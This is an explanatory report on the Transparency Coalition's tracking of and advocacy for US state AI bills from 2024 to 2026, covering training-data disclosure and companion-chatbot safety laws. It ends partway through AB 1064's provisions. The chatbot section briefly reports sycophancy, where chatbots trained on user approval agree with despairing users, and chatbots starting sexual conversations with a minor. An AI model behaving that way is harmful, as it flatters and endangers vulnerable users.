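# The Transparency Coalition's reviews of US state AI legislation, 2024–2025

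## Who the Transparency Coalition is and how it reports on legislatures

The Transparency Coalition (TransparencyCoalition.ai, or TCAI) is a Seattle nonprofit that tracks artificial intelligence bills in US state legislatures and reports which pass and which fail. It also campaigns for some of these bills. Congress has passed little law on AI, so most American rules on it come from the states. In a press release on October 30, 2025, the coalition reported nearly 600 state AI bills that year, 73 of which were enacted.

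### Founders, money and legal form

Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha founded the coalition in October 2023, according to the University of Washington article *A call for AI data transparency* (Gillam, 2024). Eleveld, a former Navy submarine officer, ran the identity-verification company Ekata, which Mastercard bought in 2021. Jaisimha has a doctorate in electrical engineering and worked at Microsoft, Amazon and RealNetworks. The two founders said in GeekWire's *Seattle tech leaders launch nonprofit to push for greater transparency* that the idea came from a fireside conversation on a camping trip.

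They first focused on training data, the text, images and recordings from which an AI model learns. They wanted standard legal definitions, public disclosure of what goes into a model, audits to check the disclosures, and a rule requiring developers to ask permission before using personal or copyrighted material. Eleveld expected such rules to make AI projects smaller and narrower because licensed data costs money, and he saw that as a benefit. The coalition's aims have since widened. Its *About us* page lists protecting citizens, "starting with kids", as the first of five principles and the rights of copyright holders as the fourth.

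Eleveld told GeekWire in 2024 that he and his wife were supplying the coalition's seed money. Its funders since then are mostly unknown. Grantable's *Transparency Coalition Ai*, a profile built from federal tax filings, lists one grant, $32,500 in 2025 from the Hug Morenz Foundation for Media Literacy. Filings appear late and would not show gifts from individuals, so the true total is probably higher. The coalition promises on its *Support us* page that donations do not influence its policy positions or editorial coverage, but it names no donors there, and outsiders cannot check the promise.

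The Transparency Coalition is a 501(c)(3) charity, and the Transparency Coalition Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organization. Both labels refer to sections of the US tax code. Donors to the charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return it may lobby only as a minor part of its work and may not support candidates for office. The Action Fund may lobby for its cause without that limit but cannot offer donors a deduction. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, an article about a different organization, points out that 501(c)(4)s can also keep their donors anonymous.

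The division is less sharp in practice. A coalition press release from May 2025 shows that Eleveld sits on both boards. The coalition also classifies its committee testimony as "education and advocacy", the tax-deductible side, while saying that this testimony "turns votes". A charity may do that within its lobbying limit, but it means the entity that publishes the reviews shares the work of persuading legislators with the Action Fund.

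### How a state bill becomes law, and where bills die

A bill becomes law in much the same way in every state except Nebraska, which has a single chamber. A legislator introduces the bill, and the chamber sends it to one or more committees that handle its subject. The committee hears supporters and opponents, then votes. If the bill would cost the state money, a fiscal committee must approve it too. The full chamber then votes, and the second chamber goes through the same steps. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. Legislators can override a veto, in most states with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

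Most bills never get that far. On average fewer than 15% of bills introduced in the states become law, by the estimate in MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, and the coalition's posts from spring 2025, collected on its *In the news* page, supply examples of the usual ways to fail:

- **Committee.** A committee can reject a bill or simply not vote on it. A Washington bill to protect children from addictive apps passed the state Senate, then stalled in a House committee.
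- **Fiscal committee.** Washington's HB 1168, on training-data disclosure, did well in two hearings and then met a budget shortfall. In California, the appropriations committees put costly bills on a "suspense file" and settle the fate of the whole batch on one day.
- **Deadline for leaving the first chamber.** Many legislatures set a date by which a bill must cross to the other chamber. One that misses it is normally finished for the session.
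- **Adjournment.** Connecticut's SB 2 passed the Senate in 2025 but never reached a House vote before the session ended, as IAPP's *US state AI legislation reviewing the 2025 session* recounts.
- **Veto.** Virginia's HB 2094 passed both chambers, and the governor vetoed it.

New York and California have two-year legislative cycles, so a bill still pending at the end of the first year can be taken up again in the second. When New York's legislature adjourned in June 2025, the coalition's *AI Legislative Update* of June 20 listed eight AI bills under a heading for those that had run out of time. It described them as left to die, but legislators could take them up again in January.

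### What the coalition publishes

The coalition's oldest ongoing publication is its bill tracker, which it had just added to its website when Gillam wrote in April 2024. Visitors can look up bills by state or issue. The coalition also makes separate lists for some subjects, such as one in March 2025 that covered 11 bills in 10 states on AI companies' liability.

The coalition publishes the updates every Friday while legislatures are in session. Each entry gives a bill's number, its author, a paragraph on what it would do, and its current committee, latest vote and next hearing. The updates are written quickly and contain errors. The June 20 update lists California's AB 853 as "AB 53", which the coalition corrected a week later. It also lists New York's S 6953 twice, once as the RAISE Act, a newly passed safety bill for the largest AI models, and once among the bills that had failed.

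Bill guides cover a single proposal in more depth. The coalition wrote a plain-language FAQ on a New Mexico bill, a guide to the RAISE Act, and a guide to the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which it reissued after legislators rewrote the bill. The annual report, 29 pages in 2025, describes the laws enacted that year state by state and identifies themes. Because it deals mainly with enacted laws, readers have to go back to the weekly posts to learn about bills that failed.

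The Transparency Coalition describes its Friday updates as covering "a variety of AI-related bills" but gives no rule for choosing among them. Its lobbying may influence the selection. The Action Fund named ten priority states for 2024 and 2025, and these included California, New York, Illinois and Texas, the only states with entries in the updates of June 20, June 27 and July 3, 2025. That is weak evidence, since most other legislatures had adjourned by late June. Earlier in the spring, the coalition also wrote about Arkansas, Nebraska, New Mexico and Virginia, which were not priority states.

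The coalition's preferences show more plainly in its wording than in its choice of what to cover. Its home page, *An independent voice for sensible AI policy*, offers news and analysis, and most of its bill entries read like a neutral digest, but its headlines often don't. It called a Utah law on mental health chatbots "a win for transparency". In its summary of the Virginia veto, it blamed lobbying by "corporate tech and Silicon Valley venture capitalists", who, it said, wanted to prevent any safeguards at all.

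### Advocacy and the four model bills

The coalition is open about being an advocate. In February 2025 it published a *Legislative update* with a headline about 11 "TCAI-backed" bills in six states, and reported that its leaders were working with legislators on them. It explains technical points to the legislators who write bills, helps with drafting, signs joint letters and sends witnesses to hearings. CalMatters, a California news organization, has a page in its hearings database, *The Transparency Coalition.AI (TCAI)*, that lists nine appearances in Sacramento between April 2025 and July 2026.

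For the 2026 sessions, the coalition also offered four model bills, which are drafts that a legislator in any state can introduce. One deals with chatbot safety, and the other three take up causes it had already followed or backed in 2025.

Content labeling tells people whether a picture or recording is real. California's AB 853, which appears regularly in the 2025 updates, takes the usual approach. It requires large online platforms to label content as authentic or AI-generated, and makers of phones and cameras to let users attach a digital signature to what they record. Likeness protection extends existing law on the misuse of a person's face or voice to AI-made copies. Product liability would make an AI company liable for the damage a faulty system causes, much as a carmaker is liable for bad brakes. Eleveld made that comparison in an interview quoted in the coalition's *Five ways states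 want to regulate AI in 2025*, a January 2025 post in which the coalition described itself and another nonprofit, the Center for Humane Technology, as champions of AI product liability. Because liability works through lawsuits and the fear of them, a state doesn't have to write detailed technical rules. The drawback is that companies learn what the law requires only as courts decide cases.

Model bills also make bill counts harder to interpret. If legislators in several states introduce the coalition's draft, a tracker will record several bills, and some of the apparent momentum will be the result of the coalition's own work.

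### The proposed federal bar on state AI laws

In June 2025, Congress was considering a clause in President Trump's budget bill that would have suspended enforcement of every state AI law for ten years. In a statement on June 26, the coalition called on both chambers to drop the clause. It argued that the wording was broad enough to cover any platform that makes automated decisions, and that the clause would block enforcement of laws already protecting children from AI-made sexual images, voters from fake election material, musicians from voice theft and older people from phone fraud. It also predicted that the clause would harm American innovation because consumers would lose trust in AI, but gave no evidence for this.

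The coalition objected that the clause would remove the states' AI rules and put nothing in their place. It accepted that federal law would override state law in the ordinary way once Congress passed AI rules of its own. Supporters of such a bar usually argue that fifty different sets of rules burden developers, and the coalition's statement does not address that argument.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the clause, and Eleveld and Jaisimha publicly thanked the two senators behind the amendment. In November 2025 Republicans in Congress were again circulating language against state enforcement, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House produced a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption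 of state laws* (2026). The dispute continued at the end of November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) described EPIC's resistance to each new attempt.

### Reporter and advocate at once: California's SB 11

SB 11, by state senator Angelique Ashby, dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated imitations of people in images, video or audio. It would have applied two existing California laws to them, one against using a person's likeness commercially without consent and one against criminal impersonation. It would also have required the state's Judicial Council to consider rules for AI-generated evidence in court. Any tool able to produce deepfakes would have had to warn users about their legal liability, with a penalty of up to $25,000 a day for omitting the warning.

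The coalition supported the bill from its first hearing. Jaisimha testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 1, 2025, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee on June 17. Eleveld testified before the Senate's public safety committee on April 22, and Steve Wimmer, the coalition's policy adviser, testified before the Assembly's public safety committee on July 1. The warning was central to Jaisimha's case. In *California bill would create a consumer warning to deter deepfakes* (April 2025), the coalition quotes him citing research on anti-piracy notices, which found that clear warnings can change users' behavior. He conceded that warnings might not stop a professional scammer.

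LegiScan's *CA SB11*, a record of every action on the bill, shows no vote against SB 11 in any committee or on either floor. The bill went onto the suspense file in both chambers and came off both times. The Assembly passed it 79–0 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the final text 37–0 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 13.

Newsom's veto message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), praised the bill's purpose and objected to the warning. Although he had just signed other bills that relied on disclosures and warnings, he thought it "unclear whether a warning would be sufficient to dissuade wrongdoers" from impersonating people. The coalition's witness, Jaisimha, had come to argue this point, but Jaisimha's evidence was about ordinary users copying films and music, and Newsom was asking about people who already mean harm. The Senate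 let the veto stand in March 2026.

The coalition usually told its readers that it had taken a side. Its reports on the April hearings name its witnesses and make clear that they spoke for the bill. Its account of the June 17 hearing names Jaisimha in the headline, the June 20 update mentions his testimony, and the July 3, 2025 update mentions Wimmer's. The coalition's posts are fuller on this point than the CalMatters database, which lacks the April 1 and July 1 hearings.

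The exception is the update of June 27, 2025, which fell between two hearings. It gives SB 11 the same plain summary as every other bill and doesn't mention the coalition's support. *Big Tuesday in Sacramento* (April 2025) records that Eleveld also testified on April 22 for SB 833, on human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, but none of the three updates from June 20 to July 3 mentions that testimony. The coalition seems to disclose its role when a staff member's appearance is the week's news. It does not routinely note which bills it backs, so someone who reads a single update can easily miss the connection.

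The coalition's hearing reports and updates on SB 11 quote the bill's author and supporters and report the unanimous votes, but they leave out the opposition. For the April 22 hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce, as lead signatory, and other business groups sent the committee a letter opposing the bill unless its author amended it (CalChamber, 2025). A summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also lists trade associations and the technology industry among the opponents. Anyone who followed SB 11 only through the coalition's coverage would have had little reason to expect a veto.

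Ashby tried again in 2026 with SB 1111, which kept the likeness provisions and dropped the warning. The bill had passed the Senate 36–0 and had no registered opposition when the same Assembly committee published its analysis, *SB 1111 (Ashby)* (2026), that June. The coalition testified at a hearing on SB 1111, but by then it had its own likeness bill, SB 1142. Senator Josh Becker's office names the coalition as that bill's sponsor in *Senator Becker Introduces Digital Dignity Act to Protect Californians*. In Sacramento, a sponsor is the outside group that brings a bill to a legislator and works for its passage.

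## Training-data disclosure in California, Washington and New York

Training-data disclosure was the coalition's first cause. Disclosure laws require AI developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model. Like SB 11, they rely on a published notice, but this notice is intended for customers, copyright holders and regulators. California passed the first such law in 2024. Washington legislators let a nearly identical bill die in 2025, and New York's legislature passed its own version in June 2026.

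### The case for a label

The coalition often compares the summary to a food label. In the Transparency Coalition's *Big win for AI transparency* (2024), Eleveld called California's version a "simple data nutrition label" like those on cereal boxes. The practical complaint was that companies were adopting AI systems without knowing what data the answers were based on. Meanwhile, authors, publishers and artists were suing OpenAI over works they believed it had used without permission, and no law required OpenAI to reveal its sources. Eleveld also argued that developers who choose their data more carefully get better results. A summary doesn't force developers to choose carefully, so this argument works only if they would be embarrassed to publish a summary that revealed poor choices.

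*AI Transparency For the Greater Good* presents the coalition's form for disclosing training data, the Data Declaration. It has 16 fields, including the dataset's owner, size and license, whether it contains personal information, and whether the people concerned opted in. The coalition likens a completed form to a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's standard assessment of a software company's security. It also calls the form the only template that fully complies with California's law. That is doubtful, because the form has no field for aggregate consumer information and none for cleaning or processing apart from anonymization, and the law requires both.

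The comparison to food labels also has limits. Nutrition labels are useful because every manufacturer reports the same quantities in the same units, and a laboratory can test the food. California's law does not set common units or provide for audits.

### California's AB 2013

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin wrote AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act. The Senate passed it 38–0, the Assembly gave final approval 75–0 on August 27, 2024, and Newsom signed it on September 28. According to the Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom's desk*, Eleveld and Jaisimha testified at committee hearings and suggested ways to strengthen and clarify the text. Eleveld assured legislators that the requirements were not heavy-handed and would not hold back small businesses.

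That September the coalition also signed a joint letter urging Newsom to approve the bill. The Transparency Coalition (2024) listed the other signatories as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild, the National Music Publishers Association, the Dataset Providers Alliance and IGGY Ventures. Several of these groups represent people or firms with work or data to license, and they stood to gain from learning what developers had used. The passages the coalition quoted from the letter are about privacy and responsible innovation rather than payment.

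The law applies to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, video or audio resembling their training data. A developer is any person, company, or state or local agency that builds such a system for public use or substantially modifies one. The law firm Pillsbury notes in *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* (2024) that this could include a business that only fine-tunes an existing model (trains it on additional data). The law applies whether or not the developer charges for the system.

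Developers had to post their first summaries on their own websites by January 1, 2026, and must do so again before each new release or substantial update. The duty reaches back to systems released since January 1, 2022. A summary must cover twelve items:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are allowed
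4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they contain personal information
8. whether they contain aggregate consumer information, which describes groups, not individuals
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or otherwise processed the data
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
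11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which is artificial data generated from a real sample

Three kinds of system are exempt: those used only for security and integrity, those used only to operate aircraft, and national security or military systems available only to a federal entity. There is no exemption for small companies.

AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. An Assembly committee expected the state to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law, and the state Justice Department has requested money for that work, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) in the newsletter Popular AI. A developer that publishes nothing, or too little, could still face a lawsuit. It is unclear how much detail a developer must publish, because the law requires only a "high-level summary".

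### What developers have published

The summaries so far are broad. OpenAI's covers its systems together and sorts the data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says collection began around 2018. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also lists general categories, including public internet data and third-party material.

These documents confirm some things that companies had been slow to state formally, such as the use of customers' data. They are much less helpful for choosing between products. If OpenAI describes all its systems at once, a customer cannot tell how the data behind one model differs from the data behind another, let alone from a competitor's. The coalition's form would have been more informative here because developers would complete it for each dataset, which AB 2013 doesn't require.

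The disclosures give artists and writers at most a starting point for finding out whether their work was used. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on a particular drawing may find a source and a range of dates to investigate, but Popular AI notes that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 412 was meant to fill that gap. It would have required developers to document copyrighted works they knew they had used and answer inquiries from the owners. The Transparency Coalition's May 30 update reported that the bill had passed the Assembly on May 12, 2025, and gone to two Senate committees. In July it became a two-year bill, which delayed further progress until 2026. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the delay in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (2025)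 and called the bill a threat to small developers. That objection is stronger against AB 412 than against AB 2013. Any developer can describe its sources in a few paragraphs, but tracing the ownership of individual works takes staff and money that a small firm may not have. AB 412 does not appear to have become law.

### The constitutional challenge from xAI

Three days before the first summaries were due, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy's guide to the case, gives the filing date as December 29, 2025. The company asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

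Its main claim rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. If the court treats the summary as ordinary compelled speech, it will apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. California will then have to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. California replies that the summary is commercial speech, a factual statement about a product, for which the test is easier to pass. Bonta argued in the brief described in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) that the information helps consumers choose between models.

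xAI also argues that AB 2013 is too vague and takes trade secrets without compensation. It says that even a partial list of sources could show competitors which data to collect. Pillsbury had pointed out in 2024 that AB 2013 doesn't explicitly allow developers to leave out trade secrets, although it doesn't override the protection trade secrets have under other California law. The state responds that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

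This answer is good in court but awkward for supporters of disclosure, because a more general summary weakens the trade-secret claim but also tells customers and copyright owners less. If California required enough detail to make the food-label comparison accurate, xAI would have a stronger case.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction on March 4, 2026. On the evidence so far, he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*).

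Outside groups filed briefs supporting the state in July. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University devoted to the First Amendment, argued that courts should review laws requiring accurate product information more leniently. Its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that the law does not seem to burden xAI unduly. A second brief came from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, another AI safety association and several researchers. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they argued that undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions and its score therefore overstates its ability. The concern is real, but a summary as broad as OpenAI's would not show whether a given test was in the data.

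The appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a fair question since the law's twelve items are only a minimum. The court had published no decision by November 28. Developers must comply in the meantime, and a win for xAI at this stage would bring only temporary relief.

### Washington's HB 1168

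Representative Clyde Shavers introduced HB 1168 in January 2025, with input from the coalition, and modeled it closely on AB 2013. The bills differed most in enforcement. According to BillTrack50, a legislative database, HB 1168 would have let the attorney general seek a civil penalty of $5,000 a day after giving a developer 45 days to correct the problem. The coalition had pointed out that anything a developer posts for Californians is visible everywhere, so a Washington law would have given the public little new information. Its main contribution would have been to let a second state enforce disclosure, with a definite fine.

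Because the attorney general would need staff to enforce the fine, HB 1168 had to pass the House Appropriations Committee as well as its policy committee. The policy committee approved it on January 28. Appropriations heard the bill on February 25, with Jaisimha among the witnesses in favor, but did not vote on it by the February 28 deadline.

The Transparency Coalition's *Tech lobby and a tight budget end bid for Washington State AI* (2025) reports the attorney general's estimate that the bill would cost $1.6 million in the 2025–2027 budget, $1 million in the next two-year budget and $0.5 million in the one after, for a total of $3.1 million over six years. The first amount was roughly 0.002% of Washington's two-year budget of about $70 billion. The state also faced a shortfall of $10–15 billion, which the bill would have increased by between 0.011% and 0.016%.

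HB 1168 clearly cost too little to unbalance the budget. But a fiscal committee decides on many small requests, and in a year of cuts it can turn down most of them without examining their merits. The shortfall explains why a bill with any cost needed determined supporters on the committee, but not why HB 1168 lacked them.

The coalition blames lobbying for the bill's failure. It says that Microsoft, Amazon and national technology lobbyists lobbied against the bill, and that a few important Democrats on the committee backed away from it even after Shavers had amended it to meet objections. It does not name the Democrats or quote the lobbyists. The coalition had helped with the bill, so it had reason to prefer an account in which powerful opponents defeated a good proposal.

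Donald Kimball of the Washington Policy Center, a free-market think tank, argues in *The legislature showed surprising restraint on AI regulations* that the bill deserved to fail. He writes that critics found it too vague and feared it would hurt Washington companies that rely on proprietary AI systems. He adds that Congress should handle the subject because separate state laws could conflict. He doesn't trace how the bill failed or discuss its cost.

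His complaint about vagueness holds up best, and the coalition's later reporting supports it. The Transparency Coalition's *Washington State AI Task Force works on getting transparency and disclosure right* (2025) recounts a July meeting at which Shavers took questions on the bill. Leah Koshiyama of Salesforce wanted a clear line between companies that create models and companies that build services on them. A representative of the state's retailers worried that a shop adjusting an AI tool could become a "developer" by accident. Ryan Harkins of Microsoft suggested that California had made a structural error by asking about the data used to train systems, because developers train models, not systems. These are drafting problems that Shavers could have fixed, and they aren't invalid just because the people who raised them had a reason to want a narrower bill.

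The worry about proprietary systems is harder to assess, since Kimball gives no example of a company the bill would have harmed, and companies selling to Californians would have to publish a summary anyway. The federal argument is weak against this bill because Shavers had copied California's law to avoid a conflict between the two, and Congress had no equivalent.

The evidence suggests that the coalition was right about the budget and probably right that business opposition mattered, but that its headline about a "tech lobby" leaves out the opponents' arguments. Some of the opponents weren't technology companies.

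Shavers planned to bring back a revised version. HB 1168 returned to the policy committee on January 12, 2026, the first day of a 60-day session, and BillTrack50 listed no further action as of February. It does not appear to have become law. If the bill stopped there, money is a less likely reason the second time, because a policy committee comes before the fiscal one. Many bills fail in short sessions because time runs out.

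### New York's A6578 and S6955

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced A6578, the Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, in March 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Senate version, S6955. The Assembly passed the bill on June 10, days before the session's scheduled end. The Senate sent it to its Rules Committee, and it advanced no further that year, according to Open States' *A 6578*. Technology lobbyists had targeted the bill in 2025, according to City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York*.

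New York's two-year legislative cycle gave the bill another chance. The Senate passed an amended version on June 4, 2026, completing its passage through both chambers, according to FastDemocracy's *A 6578*. The final text, printed as the New York State Assembly's *Artificial intelligence training data transparency act* (2025), lists the same twelve items as California's law in nearly the same words and also requires a high-level summary. It doesn't support the claim in *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, by the tracking firm MultiState, that the bill requires more detailed disclosures than California's law.

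New York's text differs only slightly from California's. It has no exemption for security and integrity systems, and it refers to a "model or service" where California's refers to a "system or service", which partly meets Harkins's objection. Like AB 2013, it sets no penalty. Developers that have already written a summary for California could probably post the same one for New York, where the first deadline is January 1, 2027.

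Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the bill, and no report of either had appeared by early December. She could also sign it in return for a promise from legislators to amend the law the following year. In late November she signed 40 other bills and vetoed 21 (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). One of the vetoed bills would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others had lobbied against it on constitutional grounds, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*.

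Hochul objected that the warning would have applied to every generative system regardless of context, including ones that produce art or fiction, and might have violated free-speech protections. That objection applies less to A6578, which requires a factual document on the developer's website and puts nothing in front of a user who is reading a story. But A6578 does compel speech, and if Hochul signs it, a developer could bring the same claims in New York that xAI has brought in California. New York's federal courts are in a different circuit, so they would not have to follow any Ninth Circuit ruling on those claims.

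## Chatbot safety laws and the bills that failed

Training-data bills stalled in Washington and New York in 2025, but several states passed laws on chatbots. In an October 2025 press release, the coalition listed California, Maine, New York and Utah, and noted that Illinois had banned AI therapy. Two stricter proposals failed that year. Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064, and New York's S5668 never reached a floor vote.

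### Why legislators turned to chatbots

The bills that drew the most attention dealt with companion chatbots, which maintain an ongoing, human-like relationship with the user. By 2025 several families had blamed a chatbot for the death of a child. The family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, sued after he died by suicide in February 2024. He had had an extended relationship with a character on Character.AI, a service for creating and talking to invented personalities. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued after he died by suicide in 2025. He had confided in ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant.

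By September 2026, there were at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, many involving children, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). Character.AI settled several of them in January 2026, including the Setzer family's. The Raine family's case against OpenAI was still open that September.

Some parents also took their case to legislators, including Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, who testified for California's SB 243 at several hearings. California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites figures from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, showing that by May 2025 nearly three-quarters of teens had tried an AI companion and more than half used one regularly. The same analysis also raises a technical concern called sycophancy. Developers train chatbots partly on users' immediate approval, so the chatbots tend to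 agree with whatever a user believes, which is dangerous when the user is in despair.

### What the 2025 laws require

The Transparency Coalition's release describes all four state laws as requiring "safety protocols and disclosure notices", but only two require both. These are the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the enacted text of SB 243, and the State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) requires only a notice. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) requires a notice but makes the safety protocol optional.

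| State | Chatbots covered | Notice that the chatbot is not human | Crisis protocol | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Those able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | To anyone who might be misled; to all known minors, with a reminder every three hours | Required, with details published online | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
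| New York | Those that simulate a sustained human-like relationship | To all users, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | Required | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| Maine | Any used in trade with consumers | To anyone who might be misled | None | Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| Utah | Those offering therapy-like conversation | Before first use, after seven days away, and whenever a user asks | Optional; helps the company in court | Division of Consumer Protection, up to $2,500 per violation |

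California's law bars companies from running a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. At a minimum, the chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made. They must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

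The provisions for known minors are narrow. A company must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. A sexual text conversation that involved neither seems to fall outside that clause. Yet NPR reports that chatbots had started unwanted sexual conversations with Juliana Montoya, a Colorado girl who began using them at 13 and died by suicide in November 2023. California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) also puts average use of Character.AI at around two hours a day, so an average user would never see the three-hour reminder.

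New York's law, enacted as part of the state budget, took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. To count as an AI companion, a system must remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a conversation on personal matters. Systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help are exempt. A maker of a general-purpose assistant could try to use that exemption. However, California's AB 1064 borrowed New York's definition, and the California analysis of the bill concluded that the definition covered the version of ChatGPT that Raine had used. New York's law has no extra rules for minors.

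Maine's law prohibits businesses from letting customers believe they are dealing with a person when they are not. It is probably aimed mainly at customer-service bots, which the California and New York laws exempt. It has little to do with teenage suicide, which the coalition gives in its release as the background to all four laws.

Utah's law covers only chatbots that people would reasonably expect to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. Companies may not sell users' messages or use them to choose advertisements. A company accused of violating the state's professional licensing law can defend itself by showing that it filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must provide for regular testing, an immediate response to acute risk of physical harm, and the involvement of licensed therapists in development. Companies don't have to file a policy,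 but those that don't can't use this defense.

The Transparency Coalition's first account of the Utah law was more accurate than its October annual summary. In spring 2025, the coalition wrote on its news page only that platforms would have to tell users they were dealing with a machine and not a human therapist. The October summary covers four laws in one sentence, so some loss of detail is understandable, but a legislator looking for precedents would conclude from it that four states required crisis protocols when only two did.

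### Illinois and AI therapy

Illinois went further than Utah on therapy. Its HB 1806 prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The release says that Illinois "banned AI therapy outright", which is fair for chatbots acting as therapists. But licensed therapists may still use AI for limited purposes, according to the Transparency Coalition's June 27, 2025 update. They may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make decisions on its own, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts.

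A well-tested mental health chatbot can operate in Utah, where it may help people who can't get an appointment with a therapist, but Illinois prohibits it no matter how good it is.

### How SB 243 changed before it passed

SB 243, by state senator Steve Padilla, was stronger in July 2025 than when Newsom signed it. The July version required reminders every three hours for all users, regular outside audits with published summaries, and reports on how often users expressed suicidal thoughts, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The coalition was one of two supporters the committee named.

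Amendments on September 4 limited the reminders to users known to be minors and the general notice to people who might be misled. They replaced the audits with companies' own reports and exempted smart speakers and some video-game characters. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns for stricter technology regulation, withdrew its support. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of the amended bill, the group said that companies could easily ignore minors' ages if the rules applied only to users they knew to be minors. It also warned that the bill would give parents a false sense of protection and set a bad precedent for other states.

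Common Sense Media withdrew too. *Regulate AI chatbots* (Lecher) reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had testified against SB 243, changed its position after the amendments. Industry support wasn't unanimous, and *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, continued to oppose the bill.

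The analysis of the amended bill still lists the coalition as a supporter. After the final votes of 33–3 in the Senate and 59–1 in the Assembly, Eleveld and Jaisimha thanked Padilla for a "critically important and timely" bill. In their statement in the California State Senate's *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*, they urged Newsom to sign it quickly and did not mention what the amendments had removed.

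There were good reasons to continue supporting SB 243. The final law kept the crisis protocol and the right to sue, and Newsom's veto of AB 1064 suggests that he might not have signed a much stronger bill. But the coalition had campaigned since its founding for audits of what AI companies disclose, and it praised this bill a week after legislators removed the audits. Its statement did not mention that other child-safety groups now considered the bill too weak to support.

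TechNet objected partly to the law's definition. It asked whether a chatbot that conducts a practice job interview is "meeting a user's social needs", and whether one that refers to earlier questions is sustaining a relationship. These questions are reasonable, since the law covers chatbots capable of meeting such needs, whatever their makers intended. TechNet also feared lawsuits over trivial faults, such as a reminder that fails to appear on time. That worry is weaker, because a person can sue only after suffering an actual injury. TechNet preferred enforcement by the attorney general alone, which would give companies one authority to ask for guidance but make families wait for the state to act.

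### Why Newsom vetoed AB 1064

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 set a much higher standard. It would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
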